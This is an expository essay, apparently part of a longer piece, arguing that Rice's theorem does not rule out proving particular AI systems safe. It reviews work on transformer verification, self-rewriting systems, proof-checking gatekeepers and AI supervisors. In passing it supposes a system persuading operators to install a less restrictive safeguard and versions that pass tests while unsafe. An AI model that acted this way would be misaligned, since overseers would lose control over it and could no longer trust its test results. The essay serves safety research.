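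Their experiment doesn't bear on the claim either. Language models debated ten ethical topics while other participants tried to change their opinions, and the researchers counted how often they succeeded. Open models changed their positions far more often than proprietary ones. Each debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes, so it was guaranteed to halt. The results are evidence of how easily these models are swayed, whether or not alignment is undecidable.

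### A misleading sentence and its correction

Sometimes a paper states the limit both correctly and incorrectly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden act. Pérez-Acle proves that if every approval needs machine-checkable evidence, no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The title has the quantifiers in the right order, but the abstract's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is the misreading.

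Pérez-Acle's claim is false even if it means only that watching a program run can never show that it is safe. The rule in question concerns a run on one fixed input, so anyone who watches a program return 0 and stop without performing the forbidden act has established that it is safe. In Pérez-Acle's experiment, sound methods certified 98.2% of 483,641 programs of up to four instructions as safe. This result refutes the sentence in the abstract, but it is not evidence about AI systems, which are vastly longer.

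The rest of the paper is careful. Pérez-Acle explicitly does not claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and notes that some operating systems already use a gatekeeper of this kind: a verifier called eBPF, which admits only those extension programs it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle also gives three conditions for the theorem to apply:

- The programs come from a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time.
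- The rule is about what a program visibly does, not about its text.
- Every approval needs evidence that a machine can check.

If all three hold, a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. Which safe programs it fails to approve depends on the gatekeeper.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker needs nearly $m$ bits of memory, if not more, to be right about *every* program that uses up to $m$ bits. Melo and colleagues make this claim too broadly when they write that establishing a property of any finite computer takes a much larger one. A checker for one program can be far smaller than the program, as the filter for the word OPEN is.

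The same ambiguity appears in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which recommends teaching Rice's theorem together with its consequences for content moderation and AI alignment. The paper states the theorem correctly, for arbitrary programs, and then concludes that guarantees of aligned behaviour "can never be total". This is right if "total" means covering every program, but wrong if it means covering everything one system might do, and a student could easily read it the second way.

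The next exercise is better. Students look for products whose advertised abilities would require deciding a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs, such as a tool that supposedly finds every security flaw in any software with no false alarms. If a company claims to have proved something about its own system, students would have to read the proof, because that claim isn't about arbitrary programs.

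## Does the limit return for many systems, or for one that rewrites itself?

The replies to the misreading so far assume that someone wants a proof about one fixed program. AI developers may be in a different position, because they train many systems and choose among them, release systems into a world nobody can fully describe, and may build systems that rewrite their own code. People have used each of these points to argue that the limit in Rice's theorem applies to AI safety after all.

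### Judging every system a developer might build

In an online discussion, a commenter argued that training an AI and then proving it safe can't work, because a trained network is a pile of numbers nobody has interpreted and, by Rice's theorem, nobody can prove anything non-trivial about an arbitrary program. Others replied that the theorem allows proofs about particular programs. The commenter answered that such a proof is no use here, because developers have to judge all the AIs their research might produce and reject the ones that fail, which the commenter considered "not usefully different from the premise of Rice's theorem".

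This is the strongest defence of the inference because it replaces a question about one system with a question about a class of systems. Questions about infinite classes can be undecidable, depending on the class.

Suppose the developer always uses the same architecture, with $N$ adjustable numbers of $b$ bits each. There are at most $2^{Nb}$ such networks, so some finite table of answers is correct for all of them. A single number can replace the table. Let $K$ be the number of networks in the class that output OPEN on some input. Given $K$, a checker can run all the networks on more and more inputs until $K$ of them have output OPEN, and the others never will. Writing down $K$ takes at most $Nb+1$ bits, about as much space as one of the networks.

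This checker is short and always right, but nobody could use it. If a billion 16-bit numbers specify each member, the class has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ members, and nobody knows $K$. The obstacle is the amount of work, which Rice's theorem does not address.

If the developer sets no limit on the size of the networks, the class is infinite. Its safety question may then be undecidable, but showing this requires an argument.

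### When undecidability passes to a smaller class

Let $C$ be a class of programs. To carry the undecidability of the valve property over to $C$, we need a translation: an algorithm $t$ that turns any program $p$ into a member $t(p)$ of $C$ such that

$$\mathrm{Safe}(p) \iff \mathrm{Safe}(t(p)).$$

Given such a translation, an algorithm that judged every member of $C$ correctly could judge any program correctly by translating it first. Rice's theorem rules this out, so no algorithm judges every member of $C$ correctly. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same method to turn questions about halting into questions about the valve. Without a translation, the theorem establishes nothing about $C$. The class could still be undecidable, but that would need a separate proof.

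Even if $C$ can express any computation, the translation into $C$ also has to preserve the property. One example of a class where it doesn't is the programs that end with a filter replacing OPEN with 0. This class can express any computation that never outputs OPEN, and any program can be translated into it by adding the filter. But the filter makes unsafe programs safe, so a verdict on the filtered program doesn't show whether the original is safe. The valve question is decidable for this infinite class, since "yes" is correct for every program in it.

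The commenter's argument works only if the developer's research could produce, for every program, a counterpart that is safe exactly when that program is safe. The counterparts would include programs that run some unrelated computation and open the valve if it finishes. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a class of programs.

### Transformers with and without limits

Researchers have found translations of this kind for idealized versions of the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines information from different positions using a mechanism called attention. Researchers usually ask whether any text makes a given transformer "accept". If accepting means outputting OPEN, this is the valve question.

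Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that the question is undecidable for transformers with only two attention layers. They showed that such a transformer can test any polynomial equation in the numbers of times that different tokens occur. For example, one transformer accepts a text of a's and b's exactly when

$$A^2 = 2B^2 + 1,$$

where $A$ and $B$ count the a's and b's. It accepts "aaabb", because $9 = 8 + 1$. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. That proof turns any halting question into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. The equation then becomes a transformer that accepts some text exactly when the program halts.

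These transformers can read texts of any length and do arithmetic with no fixed limit on precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) uses a similar idealization to show that transformers can carry out any computation. In that model, attention scores grow with the logarithm of the text's length, because otherwise a transformer could not keep its attention on a few positions in a very long text.

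Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits and read a limited amount of text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that either restriction makes the question decidable, although it stays very hard in the worst case. They also note that their undecidability result does not rule out incomplete methods.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) measures the difficulty for fixed-precision transformers in which attention picks out a single position at a time. These transformers can have any size, so the class is infinite. The paper proves that the question is decidable but *EXPSPACE-complete*, so in the worst case an algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

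To see why it is so hard, imagine a machine counting through all the binary numbers with $2^n$ digits. Bergsträßer and colleagues built a transformer that accepts only a correct step-by-step record of the count. It checks each cell in the record by looking back to the most recent cell with the same address, which shows what that cell held one step earlier. The transformer's size grows only as a fixed power of $n$, but the shortest text it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens. For $n = 10$, that is more than $10^{308}$. Such a transformer is formally unsafe, even though nobody will ever enter a text long enough to make it output OPEN.

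A limit on the length of the text excludes cases like this. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, with such a limit, deciding whether a two-layer finite-precision transformer always avoids a given output is coNP-complete. This is still hard in the worst case, but much easier than without the limit, as the table shows.

| Class of transformers | Length of text | Does any text lead to OPEN? |
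|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no fixed limit on precision | unlimited | undecidable |
| Any size, fixed precision, attention to one position at a time | unlimited | decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two layers, finite precision | limited | decidable; proving "no" is coNP-complete |
| One architecture of fixed size and precision | either | decidable by a table |

These hardness results all concern the worst transformers in a class. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their proof needs transformers that encode very large counters, and suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot do this and might be easier to verify. They also acknowledge that verifying transformers remains largely beyond the capabilities of current tools, which have made much more progress with simpler networks.

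### One approved system

Even if the class is undecidable, the developer can follow the commenter's plan and accept only systems "whose safety is assured". This requires a sound checker and one system that passes it, not a general verifier.

The plan can still fail if the checker approves too few candidates. If it approves one in a thousand, the developer has to train a thousand on average, which is easy with small networks but prohibitively expensive with the largest ones. If it approves none, the developer has nothing to release. Rice's theorem does not determine the approval rate, which depends on the checker and on how the developer builds the candidates. The commenter also observed that provably correct software comes from designing for correctness from the start, which training doesn't do. That is a good reason to expect a low approval rate from ordinary training, and it suggests that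 developers could raise the rate by designing candidates for correctness from the start.

The number of candidates matters more if the developer relies on a test that sometimes passes unsafe systems. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is safe, and the test passes every safe candidate and 1% of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 101 pass, and only one is safe. A developer who keeps training until something passes will probably release an unsafe system. So the commenter is right that choosing from many systems can be harder than judging one, but the problem here comes from the test's errors and would exist even if safety were decidable.

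### One agent in an open-ended world

Another defence concedes that a developer may have to judge only one system, but points out that the system will face endlessly many situations. *Radical Intuitionistic Rundumschlag*, a post on LessWrong, describes alignment as a step between two claims. Let $s$ stand for a situation, $a$ for an action and $\pi$ for a policy, a program that chooses an action in each situation. The claims are

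$$\forall s\ \exists a\ \ \mathrm{Good}(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists \pi\ \forall s\ \ \mathrm{Good}(s,\pi(s)).$$

The first claim is that every situation has a good action, and the second is that a single policy finds a good action in every situation. The post is right that the second claim is stronger. It adds that, without restrictions, asking for such a policy begins to resemble asking for an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no algorithm can answer.

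Whether the step works depends on whether an algorithm can check that an action is good. If one can, and we can list the possible actions, then a simple policy is to go through the list and take the first action that passes the check. This policy works in every situation because each situation has a good action, so the search always ends.

The step can fail if no algorithm can check actions. Suppose each situation presents a program and an input, the only actions are to answer "halts" or "runs for ever", and the true answer is the good one. Every situation has a good action, but no policy always finds it. If "don't know" is also acceptable, a policy can give that answer every time and always be good. Declining is acceptable in some jobs, such as a chatbot's, but a surgical robot can't always stop safely partway through an operation.

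*Radical Intuitionistic Rundumschlag* reasonably concludes that, without substantial assumptions, nobody should expect a general proof that alignment is possible or that it is impossible. It does not claim to prove alignment impossible.

*Evaluation-domain incompleteness*, another LessWrong post, makes such assumptions: the agent has limited resources, it is part of an environment that can carry out any computation, and the consequences of some range of its actions depend on such a computation. The post applies them to language models on the open internet but not to closed worlds such as chess.

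For example, an agent might be able to send a program to a server that runs it and opens a valve if the program halts. No algorithm can predict the outcome for every program the agent could send. But the agent can avoid outcomes it can't predict by sending no programs, or only programs that stop after a million steps and that it has already run itself. Since the assumption covers only some range of actions, a designer may be able to keep the agent outside that range and prove it stays there. This becomes much harder when people read the agent's messages and act on them in ways nobody can predict.

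### Stating the property and proving it

No agent can be safe in every possible environment, and we can prove this without computability theory. Suppose that sending a message in the first hour causes harm in one environment, and not sending one causes harm in another. If the two environments look the same to the agent until the hour is up, it will cause harm in one of them whatever it does.

A useful claim has to include an assumption about the environment. If $E$ stands for an environment and $A$ for the assumption, a safety claim about program $p$ has the form

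$$\forall E\ \ \big(A(E) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(p,E)\big).$$

Once someone has defined $A$ and $\mathrm{Safe}$ exactly, this is a single sentence about one program, like the one about the interpreter.

Writing the definitions may be the hardest part. In an online debate about provably safe AI, a commenter pointed out that code can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that the code will never send a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, we would need a description of every server the code might reach. If someone supplied the code of one such server, we could treat the program and the server as one larger program and try to prove that the bug never occurs. The commenter thought the problem would be much worse for synthetic DNA, because nobody has an exact description of human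 biology.

Großmann describes three obstacles to specifying what an AI should be aligned with. People have to decide what the target should be. They have to find out what people actually want and what the system's actions will lead to. The target can also change, partly because AI systems influence what people value. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a company optimize a protein interaction for a therapy. The help looks harmless, but it may turn out to be dangerous after a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction emerges.

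A general verifier would not remove these obstacles, because someone would still have to tell it which property to check. Großmann likewise treats verification as a separate problem that remains even after people agree on an exact target.

### A system that rewrites itself

Once a program changes its own code, a proof about the old version may no longer apply. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this makes it impossible to certify a general AI's safety permanently.

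The argument begins with fixed systems. According to Corollary 1, evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of "a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable, and no verifier can certify safe behaviour on all inputs. This misreads the quantifier order by applying a theorem about all programs to one system. The six-instruction interpreter is a counterexample.

Gumbau Mezquita is more accurate elsewhere, writing that an exhaustive search can determine whether any specific, fixed finite system is safe. The paper accepts that a general AI can be verified at one instant, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. This argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists"), whether it is true in all finite structures. Here too, a particular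 sentence can have a proof. The proof about the interpreter works for any amount of memory.

For systems that change, Gumbau Mezquita considers an update rule, an algorithm that takes the text of any program and always returns the text of its next version. Theorem 7 concerns a non-trivial semantic property and requires three things:

- The function that the next version computes depends only on the function that the present version computes.
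- A program that never halts on any input lacks the property, and so does its next version.
- Some program has the property, but its next version does not.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether an update leaves its status unchanged, meaning that both versions have the property or both lack it. This follows from Rice's theorem because keeping the same status after an update is itself a non-trivial semantic property. It is semantic by the first condition, and non-trivial because the program that never halts keeps its status and the program in the third condition does not.

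Theorem 7 is correct, but Corollary 4 makes two claims that do not follow from it. The first is that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will have the property, even if we know that the present version has it.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example of an update rule contradicts this. The property is "halts on every input". On input 0, the next version returns whatever the present version returns, and on every other input it runs forever. No updated program therefore halts on every input, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" correctly predicts whether the next version will have the property. Theorem 7 still holds for this rule, but only because it is undecidable whether the *present* version has the property.

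### A program that changes forever and always halts

Corollary 4's second claim is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety "only if the trace is eventually static", meaning that the system eventually stops changing what it computes. A different update rule gives a counterexample. Again, let the property be "halts on every input". If the present version computes $f$, the next version computes

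$$f'(y) = \begin{cases} f(0)+1 & \text{if } f(0) = f(y),\\ \text{no output (runs forever)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $f$ has no output at 0 or at $y$, then $f'$ has no output at $y$. An algorithm can always write the code for the next version, which runs the current version on 0 and on $y$ and compares the results.

The rule meets all three conditions of Theorem 7:

- The definition of $f'$ uses only the values of $f$, so programs that compute the same function have next versions that compute the same function.
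- If $f$ has no output anywhere, neither does $f'$. Neither version halts on every input.
- If $f$ is the identity function, $f(y) = y$, the present version halts on every input. But $f(y)$ equals $f(0)$ only when $y = 0$, so $f'(0) = 1$ and the next version runs forever on every other input.

Now start with a program that returns 0 on every input. After $n$ updates, the system returns $n$ on every input, as we can prove by induction:

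1. Before any updates, it returns 0 on every input.
2. Suppose that after $n$ updates it returns $n$ on every input. Then $f(0) = f(y) = n$ for every $y$, so the next version returns $n+1$ on every input.

The system computes a different function after every update, yet every version halts on every input. A single proof that they all halt covers every version, and Peano arithmetic can express it.

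For this update rule, no algorithm can correctly predict for every program whether an update preserves the property of always halting. Take any program $q$ and input $x$, and let $T$ be the program that returns 1 on input $y$ if $q$ halts on $x$ within $y$ steps, and 0 otherwise. $T$ always halts, and $T(0) = 0$. If $q$ never halts on $x$, $T$ returns 0 everywhere, so its next version also always halts. If $q$ does halt on $x$, $T$ returns 1 on large inputs, and its next version runs forever on those. An algorithm that made this prediction correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to handle programs that always halt.

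Gumbau Mezquita's proof of Corollary 4 does not distinguish between these cases. It relies on the claim that an algorithm that certified every version of one system would contradict Theorem 7. But Theorem 7 rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, and the versions of one system are only some of the programs.

### Changing everything except the safeguard

A program that only counts its own updates is enough to refute Corollary 4, because the corollary covers every update rule that meets the conditions. But such a program is nothing like a general AI, so a more capable system would be a better guide to AI.

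The six-instruction interpreter is an example. A program running inside it can write a new program into memory, run that, and keep replacing itself forever. Its versions can carry out any computation, yet the earlier proof shows that none of them ever sends a packet. Theorem 7 as stated doesn't cover "never sends a packet", because a program that runs forever without doing anything has that property. A similar theorem does cover it, so the proof works because it depends on the part of the system that stays fixed, not because of the gap in Theorem 7.

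Gumbau Mezquita says that safeguards like this sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. They do, since no version can rewrite the interpreter. The proof also assumes that nobody else replaces the interpreter, so it would no longer cover a system that persuaded its operators to install a less restrictive one.

A more flexible design lets the system replace all of its code except a gatekeeper, which accepts a new version only with a proof, in a sound theory, that the version is safe. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too. Because of Löb's theorem, the designer has to justify this reasoning in a stronger theory than the one the gatekeeper uses. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a series of certificates, one for each version, "never composes into a single certificate of persistence". A proof by induction can provide that single certificate, because it covers the rule for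 accepting new versions and doesn't have to examine each one. The system may get stuck if it can't find a proof for any improvement, but it keeps running a safe version.

Gumbau Mezquita correctly warns that if a new version starts acting before the check is finished, nobody knows for a time whether that version is safe. Keeping the old version in charge until the check is finished avoids this but delays the switch.

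Testing each version is not a substitute for such a check. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system whose version $t$ behaves correctly on inputs from 0 to $t$ and incorrectly on all larger ones. If the tests for version $t$ cover only the inputs it handles correctly, every version passes its tests but is unsafe. This is a good argument against relying on a growing set of tests. Gumbau Mezquita then claims that any verifier that finishes must examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour. This claim, like Agarwal's similar one, is true of testing but not of proof.

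Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AI to supervise another, and argues that an adequate supervisor would have to be a general AI that rewrites itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a short, fixed program, even if finding the proofs takes a far more capable system. People need to verify the checker only once, even if the supervised system changes, provided that system can't alter the checker.
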